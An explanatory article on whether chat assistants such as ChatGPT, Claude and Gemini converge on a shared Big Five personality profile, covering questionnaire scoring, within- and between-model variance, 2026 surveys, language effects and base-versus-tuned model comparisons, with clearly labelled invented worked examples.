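# Convergence of commercial chat assistants on a shared personality profile

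## What personality scores of chat assistants are, and what it means for them to converge

Chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. For several years researchers have given these assistants the personality questionnaires that psychologists give to people, and the results look similar across developers. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *LLMs Aren’t Human* and found that the models tend to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, with mixed findings for extraversion.

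Researchers sometimes call this likeness convergence. The word covers several findings that need different evidence and can be true independently of one another. Distinguishing them requires knowing roughly how developers make an assistant and, more exactly, how a personality score is produced.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the network books, articles, websites and code, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both follow questions in real documents. It has no settled character. When it completes a personality questionnaire, the number it produces is a prediction of how such a document would continue, and the implied respondent could be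 anyone.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers train the base model on example requests paired with good answers, and it starts to answer requests instead of merely continuing their text. In preference training, which follows, people or another model compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then train the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method, skips the second model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

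An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through some or all of this further training. All commercial chat assistants are instruction-tuned models. The assistant persona of such a model is the character it shows when nobody has given it a role. Some developers also do character training, which aims to give the model a personality and values they have chosen beforehand.

### How a questionnaire becomes a score

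Most of the studies use the Big Five, five dimensions psychologists use to describe how personalities differ. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and diligence, extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism covers a tendency to worry and get upset. Psychologists identified these dimensions by studying the words people use to describe one another's character.

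A Big Five questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The respondent rates each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, while another common test, the IPIP-NEO, has 300, or 60 for each trait. A trait's score is the average rating on its items, so it also runs from 1 to 5.

Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement with them lowers the trait score. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate this with two neuroticism items, "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". Before averaging, the scorer flips the rating on the reverse-keyed item by subtracting it from 6. If a calm respondent rates the two items 2 and 4, the 4 becomes a 2, and the neuroticism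 score is 2.

The flipping guards against response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. A respondent who rates everything 4 scores 3.1 for neuroticism on the IPIP-NEO, close to the midpoint, because 33 of the neuroticism items are forward-keyed and 27 are reverse-keyed. On a test with only forward-keyed items, the same respondent would score 4 and appear to have an anxious temperament. The choice of items can therefore change what a score means. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports extraversion from the forward-keyed items alone, because the models had also tended to agree with the reverse-keyed ones.

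Reverse-keyed items do not help against socially desirable responding, which is choosing the answer that makes the best impression. A respondent who wants to look good will deny worrying and claim to stay calm, giving the same answers as someone who is calm.

Researchers who test a model face choices that do not arise with people. A model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues from, so careful researchers send each item as a fresh request. They may ask for a number, or they may compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "1", "2" and so on, as Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did with Google's PaLM models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Sometimes the model gives no usable answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to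 nine assistants and tried each item up to five times. About 13% of the items still had no valid rating, including about a quarter of the extraversion items on their Big Five test. They averaged the remaining items, which is reasonable, but it means that two assistants' extraversion scores may be based on different items.

Researchers also repeat the test, because the same model can answer the same item differently. The model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks something other than the most likely answer. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested six models at several temperatures and found that neuroticism and extraversion scores changed with temperature.

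Studies differ in what they count as a repetition, and the difference affects what the spread in scores measures. Shao and colleagues ran the identical test five times in each of two languages. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, crossed three sets of standing instructions with three temperatures and three runs, which gives 27 answers per item. Serapio-García and colleagues used 1,250 versions of the prompt, each telling the model to answer as a person with a short life story (a truck driver, for example, or a widow who takes photographs). The spread in that last design mostly reflects how well a model plays different people, so it is weak evidence about the assistant persona.

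Values questionnaires work much like trait questionnaires, but they measure what respondents consider important rather than how they behave. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into types such as achievement, security, conformity and benevolence. His questionnaire describes people who each care about something of this kind, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant each is when they judge right and wrong, and how far they agree with related moral statements. The ranking of values usually matters more than how high each one scores, since nearly everyone thinks both fairness and safety are good.

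### Four claims under one word

Suppose that researchers have tested a number of assistants, several times each. "The assistants have converged" could then mean any of four things.

Convergence could mean that the assistants share a profile, with average scores that are high on the same traits and low on the same traits. To show this, researchers need raw scores on all five traits from a good number of models, and a reference point for calling those scores high or low. The midpoint of the scale will do, but a sample of people is better, and Meyer and colleagues had one of 20,993. Some ways of presenting scores hide a shared profile completely. The Big Five results for the 25 models mentioned above are z-scores, which give each model's distance from the average of the 25 in units of the group's standard deviation. The group average is therefore zero on every trait, whatever the raw scores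 are.

Convergence could mean that between-model variance is low, so the average scores of different models lie close together. This is a stronger claim, and it needs repeated runs of every model, because some of the spread between averages is noise. It also needs a comparison to define "low", such as the variance among people who took the same test or among base models. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) attributes 3% of total score variance to differences between 244 models. Because such a figure is a share, it also depends on how much everything else in the data varied, and it can fall without the models moving closer together.

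Convergence could also mean low within-model variance, where one model gets about the same score each time. Repeated runs of a single model can show this, but they can't show how that model compares with another. A finding that further training makes scores more stable is therefore about each model separately. Psychologists expect a trait to be stable within an individual and to differ between individuals, so low within-model variance is a reason to say that assistants have personality traits, and low between-model variance is a reason not to.

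Finally, convergence in the literal sense means that the models were once further apart and have moved closer together. To show this over training, researchers would compare the distances between several base models with the distances between their instruction-tuned versions. A rise in every model's agreeableness would not be enough, because models that all shift by the same amount stay equally far apart. To show convergence over time, researchers would need results for successive releases from several developers on the same test with the same wording. Such results are hard to get. Shao and colleagues tested their nine assistants in April 2026 and again in June, but they changed the instructions in between, and they say the comparison may mix the effect of the wording with changes in the deployed models.

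### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. Three assistants (A, B and C) and three base models (X, Y and Z) take an agreeableness test five times each.

| Model | Five runs | Mean | Variance across runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 4.0, 4.2, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.005 |
| Assistant B | 4.4, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.005 |
| Assistant C | 4.7, 4.7, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.005 |
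| Base model X | 3.5, 1.9, 2.0, 2.9, 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.44 |
| Base model Y | 3.9, 2.3, 3.0, 2.5, 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.41 |
| Base model Z | 3.1, 4.3, 2.7, 3.5, 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.35 |

The assistants share a high score, with a mean of 4.4, and the base models score around the midpoint, with a mean of 3.0.

A model's variance across runs is the sum of its scores' squared distances from their mean, divided by the number of runs minus one. For assistant A that is (0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.005. Within-model variance averages 0.005 for the assistants and 0.40 for the base models, which is eighty times as high.

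Between-model variance is the same calculation applied to the three means. The assistants' means lie 0.3, 0 and 0.3 from their group mean, which gives (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the base models. Both figures include noise, because each mean comes from five noisy runs. This noise adds a fifth of the within-model variance to the spread of the means, or 0.001 for the assistants and 0.08 for the base models. Subtracting it leaves 0.089 and 0.080, so the assistants differ from one another about as much as the base models do. Their variance was lower before the correction because their scores vary less between runs.

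The assistants are also easy to tell apart. One can test this by leaving out one run, recomputing that model's mean from its other four runs, and assigning the run to the model in its group with the nearest mean. This identifies the right model for all 15 assistant runs and for 7 of the 15 base-model runs, where random guessing would get 5. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on the answers of their nine real assistants, and it did far better than chance at telling them apart.

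Now suppose that A, B and C are the instruction-tuned versions of X, Y and Z. Training raised the three scores by 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and the gap between the lowest and the highest model shrank from 0.8 to 0.6. But with runs this noisy, the gap between two base-model means has a standard error of about 0.4, so a change of 0.2 is no evidence that the models moved towards one another. The example shows only that all three scores rose. Other invented numbers could have given a different result, so the group mean alone does not show whether the models converged.

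Trait scores also hide differences between individual items because they average over them. Two assistants could both score 4.4 on agreeableness while one agrees most with the items about trust and the other with the items about cooperation. In a related setting, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured such differences in *Machine individuality*. They had ten instruction-tuned models rate over 100,000 words on scales such as pleasantness and concreteness, five times each. They then split each rating into the part shared across models, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to that word, and noise. The particular responses, which a comparison of average scores would have missed, made up 16.9% of the variance on average.

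### Candidate explanations

Assistants from different companies might score alike on personality questionnaires for several reasons. Raters everywhere may reward the same patient and helpful manner during preference training. Meyer and colleagues note that developers publish detailed specifications of the personality they intend, and developers may intend similar ones. Shared pretraining text might also explain the similarity, because developers draw on much the same books and web pages. Or the similarity may be an artifact of the questionnaire's items and scoring, in which case it need not appear outside the questionnaire.

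## Questionnaire surveys of finished assistants

The most direct way to compare assistants is to give the released versions the same questionnaire without assigning them a character. Several groups published such surveys in 2026, and most found high conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. The surveys agree less on how much the assistants differ from one another, partly because the groups measured different things.

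### Which traits come out high and low

Shao and colleagues tested nine assistants in April 2026. Six came from American companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google. The other three were Chinese: DeepSeek-V3.2, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. On a 50-item Big Five test, most of them scored high on openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Averaged across the nine models, scores for openness, emotional stability and conscientiousness were among the furthest above their scale midpoints of the 20 dimensions in the study's seven questionnaires. Results on the moral scales were also prosocial.

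The models' Big Five scores overlapped most with human scores on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models generally scored higher than people and differed less from one another. The gap was widest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. The narrower spread is harder to interpret than the higher scores, because nine models are a small sample for estimating spread, however often each one takes the test.

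Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz also compared chatbots with people, in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), they gave standard questionnaires to 70 people and seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT, Llama-3, Gemma, Gemini, Phi-3 and Orca-2. The chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. Shao and colleagues found a similar profile. Since several of the models Körner's team tested are old, including Orca-2 (2023) and Phi-3 (2024), the similarity suggests that the profile has existed for a few generations of models.

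Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, 30 times in each test language. The study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* and was reported by the technology site Digital Trends. The chatbots described themselves in stable and favourable terms, stressing cooperativeness and dependability and reporting very little negative emotion. No chatbot fully matched the people of its own country in survey data from the United States, China and France.

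Earlier studies had similar results. The journal article *AI Psychometrics* gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to six English-language models that predate the current assistants, and called their profiles "surprisingly homogeneous". A 2024 study of seven models, *Personality testing of large language models*, found high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others).

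A large survey, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), does not fit this pattern. It gave 22 models eleven questionnaires in Russian and reported high neuroticism in almost all of them. The questionnaires included the Big Five Inventory-2, which the Chinese researchers used, but also five that screen for anxiety, depression and other symptoms, and an older personality test by the psychologist Hans Eysenck.

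Several things could explain the difference. Fedorinina and colleagues rescaled every score to 0–100 and listed each model's five most pronounced traits, so a trait could make the list without being high by human standards. They also put a whole questionnaire into a single prompt, so each answer could influence the next, whereas Shao and colleagues sent each item in a new request. Finally, the Eysenck neuroticism scores varied a lot between runs, while Big Five Inventory-2 scores hardly changed. The result is a reason to doubt that low neuroticism holds on every test, but it is weaker evidence that the models score as anxious on the tests where other groups found them calm.

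| Survey | Assistants | Questionnaire | Test language | Runs per assistant | Reported profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | 9, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50-item Big Five markers, plus six others | English, Chinese | 5 per language | High openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability |
| University of Science and Technology of China, in Digital Trends | 5, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Big Five Inventory-2 | English, Mandarin; also French for Le Chat | 30 per language | Cooperative and dependable, little negative emotion |
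| Fedorinina and colleagues | 22 | Big Five Inventory-2, plus ten others | Russian | 3 at each of four temperature settings | High neuroticism in almost all models |
| Körner and colleagues, in Nautilus | 7, including Llama-3 and Gemini | Standard Big Five questionnaire | German for the written self-descriptions | Repeat test of one chatbot a day later | More agreeable and conscientious than 70 people, less neurotic |

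The raw means from these surveys shouldn't be compared directly, because the questionnaires contain different items and the research groups scaled the scores differently. The direction of each trait is comparable, as is the assistants' position relative to people in surveys that tested both.

Shao and colleagues call the shared pattern "alignment-shaped" and regard it as consistent with pressures that developers have in common, such as preference training and safety objectives. That may well be right, but a survey of finished assistants can't confirm it. Every model had already gone through pretraining and all the later stages, so the scores would look the same whichever stage produced them. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions scored higher on socially desirable traits.

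The surveys also provide little evidence about behaviour. Körner and colleagues went beyond rating scales and asked the chatbots to describe themselves in writing. According to Nautilus, human judges could identify traits such as openness and conscientiousness from a few paragraphs. These descriptions are still self-reports, however. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire profiles with what models do in realistic scenarios and found little agreement.

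### How far the assistants differ

The largest survey comes from Zierahn and colleagues, who tested 244 models from 49 model families (groups of related models, such as the Llama series). They first checked five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning that the items describe something the respondent could do or be. The original items, written for people, fell short. One common Big Five item is "I get chores done right away", which doesn't apply to a chat assistant. Items adapted for language models did well enough, and the researchers used the best of the five questionnaires for the survey.

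Differences between models accounted for 3% of total score variance, which the paper took as evidence that Big Five tests capture no meaningful differences between the models. The figure is not a share of the spread found among people, nor does it mean that models differ by 3% of the scale. How small it is depends on what makes up the other 97%, which the paper's abstract does not list.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the total variance covers all five traits, and the average model scores 4.5 on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, 3.5 on extraversion and 1.5 on neuroticism. These averages have a variance of 1.36 because models score high on some traits and low on others. Suppose also that models differ from each other on each trait with a standard deviation of 0.2, a variance of 0.04. Leaving out noise, the share due to models is 0.04 / (1.36 + 0.04),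 or about 3%. A gap of 0.2 points would still be easy to detect if each model repeated its scores to within 0.05.

If the researchers instead calculated the share separately for each trait, the large differences between traits would not count toward the total, and the remaining 97% would have to come from sources such as repeated runs and changes of wording. Differences between models would be small compared with this noise, so a single test score would hardly help to distinguish models. Both readings are compatible with a shared profile, but only the second would mean that a model's own scores vary far more than the averages of different models do.

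Zierahn and colleagues also examined whether the five traits are as distinct in models as they are in people. Among people, sociability is only weakly related to tidiness, which is why psychologists count these as separate traits. In the models, four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so any two of them shared at least about 85% of their variance. In effect, the questionnaire measured two traits instead of five.

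The merged trait may well be how favourably a model describes itself. If some models have had more of the training that pushes scores in the desirable direction, scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and the rest would correlate across the sample. Response bias could produce a similar result, and Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the apparent differences between models to it.

Despite the collapse, models still differ on more than one dimension. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* introduces 240 items written specifically for language models and reports five factors, or groups of items whose scores rise and fall together across models. One factor was verbosity, which no Big Five test measures. The factors stayed nearly the same when the researchers averaged each model's 15 runs before the analysis, so they reflect differences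 between models rather than noise between runs.

The researchers also repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer family each time. In 13 of the 17 repeats, all five factors closely matched the originals. The largest change was in the verbosity factor, when they left out OpenAI's four models. Because they used only 25 models and 240 items, they don't claim the same five factors would appear in another set of models. Still, using a human questionnaire seems to hide some of the ways assistants differ.

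Smaller surveys often report significant differences between models on the Big Five. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found them on four of the five traits across six models in 2025. *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* reports differences among the April 2024 versions of ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3 Opus and Grok. Shao and colleagues found differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions after correcting for the number of comparisons, and on 18 with a test that uses only the rank order of the scores.

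These results do not necessarily contradict those of Zierahn and colleagues, because a significance test measures only whether the gap between two models is larger than their run-to-run noise would produce. Assistants give nearly the same answers each time, so even a small gap can be significant. The number of significant results is therefore weak evidence of whether the models are far apart by human standards.

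Shao and colleagues' results provide a better argument for real differences. Openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness were among the dimensions on which the models differed most, and they are also high in the shared profile. So a trait can be high in nearly all assistants and still vary between them. The two Gemini models differed clearly on conscientiousness and emotional stability, although both were Google models of the same generation. The two Claude models, by contrast, were the most similar pair in the survey. Having the same developer evidently doesn't fix a model's scores, so a shared aim among developers would not be enough to explain the similarity between different companies' models either.

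### Why a shared profile does not prevent identification

Shao and colleagues trained their classifier on four of the five runs and tested it on the fifth. Using only the item ratings, it identified the correct model in 81% to 83% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. Adding data on which items a model had left unanswered raised the best result to about 84%.

This is compatible with a shared profile because the classifier uses individual items. If two assistants differ by 0.3 points on every item, and each answer varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, then assigning a single answer to the assistant with the nearer average would be right 62% of the time. With 50 such items and independent noise, it would be right 98% of the time, because the small differences add up. Accuracy would be the same if some differences were positive and others negative, so that they cancelled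 out in the trait averages.

The classifier can identify a model from differences that have nothing to do with personality. A habit of choosing 4 where another model chooses 5 would help it as much as a real difference in kindness. In Shao and colleagues' results, the classifier still identified the model 67% to 78% of the time when it was given only a record of which items each model had failed to answer, not the ratings. This is good evidence that assistants have stable habits when they take questionnaires, which makes it hard to argue that they are interchangeable. It doesn't show whether users would notice the same differences in conversation.

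Stability varies between models. In Shao and colleagues' survey, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent across runs, and Kimi K2 was less so. Fedorinina and colleagues measured the spread of each score as a percentage of its mean. About half of their 22 models stayed below 20%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4 exceeded 33%. They caution that the percentage gets very large when the mean is close to zero, as it is for some depression scales. The personality questionnaires were among the most stable and the anxiety and depression questionnaires among the least, so a model may be consistent on one test but not on another.

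Older results on repeated testing are less favourable. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities* reports that in the 2024 study of seven models, Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered more consistently over time than GPT-4 and Gemini, whose answers varied.

### Items that assistants leave unanswered

In Shao and colleagues' survey, 13% of items received no valid rating. These cases include refusals, replies that the item does not apply to an AI, and output that could not be converted into a rating. The share was 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about 3% for the Claude models, 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The Chinese assistants as a group had a higher rate than the others (26% against 7%), but there were only three of them, and rates also varied a lot within companies, as with the two Gemini models.

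Valid answers are missing most often where the shared profile depends on self-description. On the Big Five test, 27% of the emotional-stability items and 22% of the conscientiousness items had no valid answer. For items about dominance, sadistic impulses and excusing harm, the share was below 3.4%. Assistants seem to deny cruelty readily but often give no valid answer about whether they get stressed. The calmness score, one of the most striking parts of the profile, is therefore based on some of the least complete data.

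Shao and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per item and counted the first valid rating, which makes reluctant models look more willing than they are. If a model declines an item 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it declines all five times is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The item would therefore receive a rating in two thirds of the administrations, and the analysis would treat that rating like any other. The researchers also limited each reply to 32 tokens, so an item could go unanswered if the model began with an explanation.

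Other groups handle refusals differently, and their choices affect which assistants appear in the results. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* repeated each question until the model gave a valid number, so its data contain no refusals. *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* left out ChatGPT-4 because it kept refusing to discuss emotions, stress and personality, and used the older ChatGPT-3.5 instead. This exclusion is understandable, since missing answers can't be scored, but it limited the survey to assistants that were willing to describe themselves as if they had a personality. That willingness is arguably one of the larger differences between assistants.

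The wording of the instructions also matters. When Shao and colleagues tried a second version, the number of unanswered items changed more on the Big Five test than on any of their other questionnaires. Both versions told the models to answer as an AI. How a model interprets that instruction probably determines whether it treats "I am the life of the party" as an item it can answer.

### The language of the test

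If the profile is a property of the assistant, it should stay roughly the same when the questionnaire is translated. The *Royal Society Open Science* study tested this by giving assistants the same 60 statements in English and Mandarin. Digital Trends reported that ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin on open-mindedness (the study's name for openness). DeepSeek-V3's average fell slightly, from 4.83 to 4.81. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out more conscientious in Mandarin and reported less negative emotion.

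The site presented this as chatbots showing different personality traits in different languages, but the changes in open-mindedness are tiny. They matter mainly because the differences between assistants are also tiny. In English, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.09 points higher on open-mindedness than ChatGPT-4o, and in Mandarin the two scored the same, so a ranking of these models on this trait would depend on the language of the test.

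Shao and colleagues also found that their nine models, on average, scored higher on extraversion in Chinese than in English, and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had moved the opposite way on openness and emotional stability, so there is no general "Chinese effect" to subtract from the scores. Every model also left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese (17% against 9% overall, and 34% against 6% for Kimi K2), so some of the shift between languages could come from averaging different items.

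A classifier could still recognise models across languages. It scored up to 78% when trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, and 73% the other way round, both lower than its score within a single language. So assistants keep many but not all of their habits when the language changes, and both surveys found a moderate shift.

Language may act partly by suggesting who is speaking. *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, reports that ChatGPT showed different personalities in different languages. It also reports that ChatGPT adopted national stereotypes when talking with English speakers from different countries. Translation can't explain this second result, because the language stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that the model draws on what its training text says about people from each country. Questionnaires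 that leave the respondent's identity open would make this more likely, and instructions to answer as an AI should reduce it.

None of the surveys fully separates these possibilities. The *Royal Society Open Science* researchers acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or how a model understood the translated statements. Fedorinina and colleagues had no English version of their test, so it's impossible to tell whether the high neuroticism they found has anything to do with Russian.

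### Newer models and assistants with memory

Developers replace assistants faster than researchers publish surveys. The named versions in the *Royal Society Open Science* study date from 2023 to early 2025, and the newest model Shao and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4. Fedorinina and colleagues come closest to the current models, having tested DeepSeek-V4 through the API and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and a few others through consumer apps.

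The test of the apps instead compared chatbots with their users. Fifteen Russian-speaking volunteers, aged 22 to 33, filled in the eleven questionnaires and then asked their usual chatbot, which can remember earlier conversations, to do the same. Fedorinina and colleagues found correlations between the users' answers and those of their chatbots, so an assistant's profile may partly follow the person using it.

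Fifteen volunteers used seven models, about two people per model, and they had chosen the models themselves. A correlation could therefore mean that the chatbot had adapted to its user or that people prefer chatbots that resemble them, or it could mean very little because the sample was so small. If the effect is real, it complicates the idea of an assistant's default state, because surveys that use programming interfaces test a model with no history, while many users talk to one that has some information about them.

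A profile measured on one model is weak evidence about its successor. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, for example, had clearly different profiles although Google released them in the same generation. A shared pattern that has appeared in models from several years and companies is more likely to persist, at least in broad outline, than small differences between products.

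## Base models and their instruction-tuned versions compared

Giving the same questionnaire to a base model and its instruction-tuned version tests where the shared profile comes from more directly than surveying finished assistants does. Both versions have the same pretraining, so any difference in their scores must come from the later training or from how the researchers asked the questions.

Companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial assistants. Serapio-García and colleagues, for example, could not compare GPT-4o with its base version because OpenAI offers no public one. Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose developers publish both versions, and applying it to ChatGPT or Claude requires an extra assumption.

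### Six pairs of open models

Han and colleagues tested six small open base models from four developers and the tuned version of each. They used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to manage one's thoughts, feelings and actions in pursuit of a goal. Each model answered every item 27 times, with a system prompt that was either empty or read "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions".

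Tuning moved the scores towards the profile seen in the surveys. Openness rose by about 1.5 standard deviations and agreeableness by about half of one, while neuroticism fell by about one. Self-regulation also rose. Zierahn and colleagues found a shift in the same direction when they compared base and tuned models, so the result isn't limited to these six pairs.

The findings on conscientiousness are less consistent. It was one of the two traits with the widest gap between assistants and people in Shao and colleagues' study, but Han and colleagues do not list it among the main shifts in their model-by-model profiles. Self-regulation is closely related to conscientiousness, so the difference may come from which items each questionnaire includes. The shifts are measured in standard deviations, not points on the five-point scale, so we can't tell from a rise of 1.5 whether the tuned models ended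 up near 4 or near 5.

Part of the shift may come from the prompts. Han and colleagues ended the base models' prompt with the words "My rating is", so that a number would be the natural continuation, and wrote a separate prompt for the tuned models. This was sensible, because a base model might otherwise continue with another question, but it means the wording changed along with the training. The instruction "You are a helpful assistant" probably made the shift smaller. To a base model it is only the opening of a document, but it hints at who is answering, which would tend to bring the base model's answers closer to an assistant's.

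Han and colleagues also found that tuning strengthened the correlations between traits. Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose and fell together, and neuroticism moved the opposite way. They compare this with the pattern in people, but it also fits the merged trait that Zierahn and colleagues found, which may only be how favourably a model describes itself. The scores poorly predicted how the same models behaved in separate tasks.

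### What the fall in variability measures

Scores also varied less after tuning on five of the six measures, all except agreeableness. Han and colleagues report the drop as 40% in their text and as 60 to 66% in a figure caption. The two figures agree if the first describes the standard deviation and the second the variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 40% drop in standard deviation is a 64% drop in variance (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). This is the most likely explanation, although only the arithmetic supports it.

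The fall is mostly in within-model variance, so it is weak evidence that the models became alike. Pooling the scores of several models would not solve the problem. Suppose that six base models have average openness scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that each model's own score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8. Tuning halves the standard deviation between runs and leaves the one between models unchanged. The variance of the pooled scores falls from 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73 to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, a drop of 66%, and their standard deviation falls by 41%. Han and colleagues report falls of about this size, but the six models in the example are exactly as far apart as before.

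A tuned model can score more steadily than its base model without having a more settled character. It usually puts most of its probability on one answer, so raising the temperature does little to change its answers. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts in language models, starts from earlier evidence that training after the base stage makes outputs less diverse in general. If so, questionnaire scores would become steadier even if the training had nothing to do with personality.

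Agreeableness is an awkward exception. It is the trait that one would most expect raters to reward, and it rose without becoming steadier.

### How reliable a base model's score is

A change from "variable" to "stable" is hard to interpret if the first score meant nothing. Serapio-García and colleagues looked into this by comparing six base models with tuned models of the same size and family: one pair of Google's PaLM models, three of Meta's Llama 2, and one each of Mistral and Mixtral. They measured reliability, meaning how far the items for one trait agree with each other, partly with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

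α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next, their total varies much more than it would if they were unrelated, and alpha is close to 1. Alpha is about 0 for unrelated items. The respondents here were the 1,250 versions of the prompt. Both tuned PaLM models with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The base model of the same size scored between −0.55 and 0.67.

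A negative alpha is odd, and response bias may explain it. Suppose a model tends to choose high numbers under some versions of the prompt and low numbers under others, whatever the statement. On a four-item scale with two reverse-keyed items, flipping the reverse-keyed ratings makes this habit push two scores up and two down, so it cancels out of the total. If the habit has a variance of 0.2 and each item adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5, the four item variances sum to 2.8, the total has a variance of only 2.0, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 2.8/2.0) = −0.53. Response bias alone can therefore produce values like the lowest one for PaLM. Differences between the researchers' prompts could have triggered this bias, since some labelled the options 1 to 5 and others A to E.

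The two Big Five tests also gave inconsistent results. Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each model's IPIP-NEO and Big Five Inventory scores for each trait, then averaged the correlations across the five traits.

| Model | Correlation between the two tests, base version | Tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
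| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

A base model that scored as open on one test was no more likely to score as open on the other. For PaLM, scores on different traits had a stronger average correlation (0.29) than scores on the same trait (0.05), which is again what one would expect if the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the content of the questions.

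Reliability improved with size among the tuned models but not among base models of the same family, so the base models' poor results aren't simply due to small models being unable to follow a questionnaire. Tuning wasn't always enough, since the tuned Mistral 7B remained unreliable. Serapio-García and colleagues point out that reliability and validity improved along with performance on tests of reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and they suspect that the same mechanisms lie behind both. On this view, tuning teaches a model to take a questionnaire, and a measurable profile is partly a by-product of that.

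These results don't prove that the base models' average scores are noise, though. Most details in the prompts' life stories said little about personality. One described someone whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli and whose mother works at a bank. A good predictor of human text would have little basis for making such a person more or less anxious than anyone else, so its answers would vary mainly with the wording and labels of the prompt, and both alpha and the correlation between tests would be low. The base models failed to turn thin descriptions into consistent characters. Tuned models did this very well, but it is a skill in role play and perhaps not one that a base model should show.

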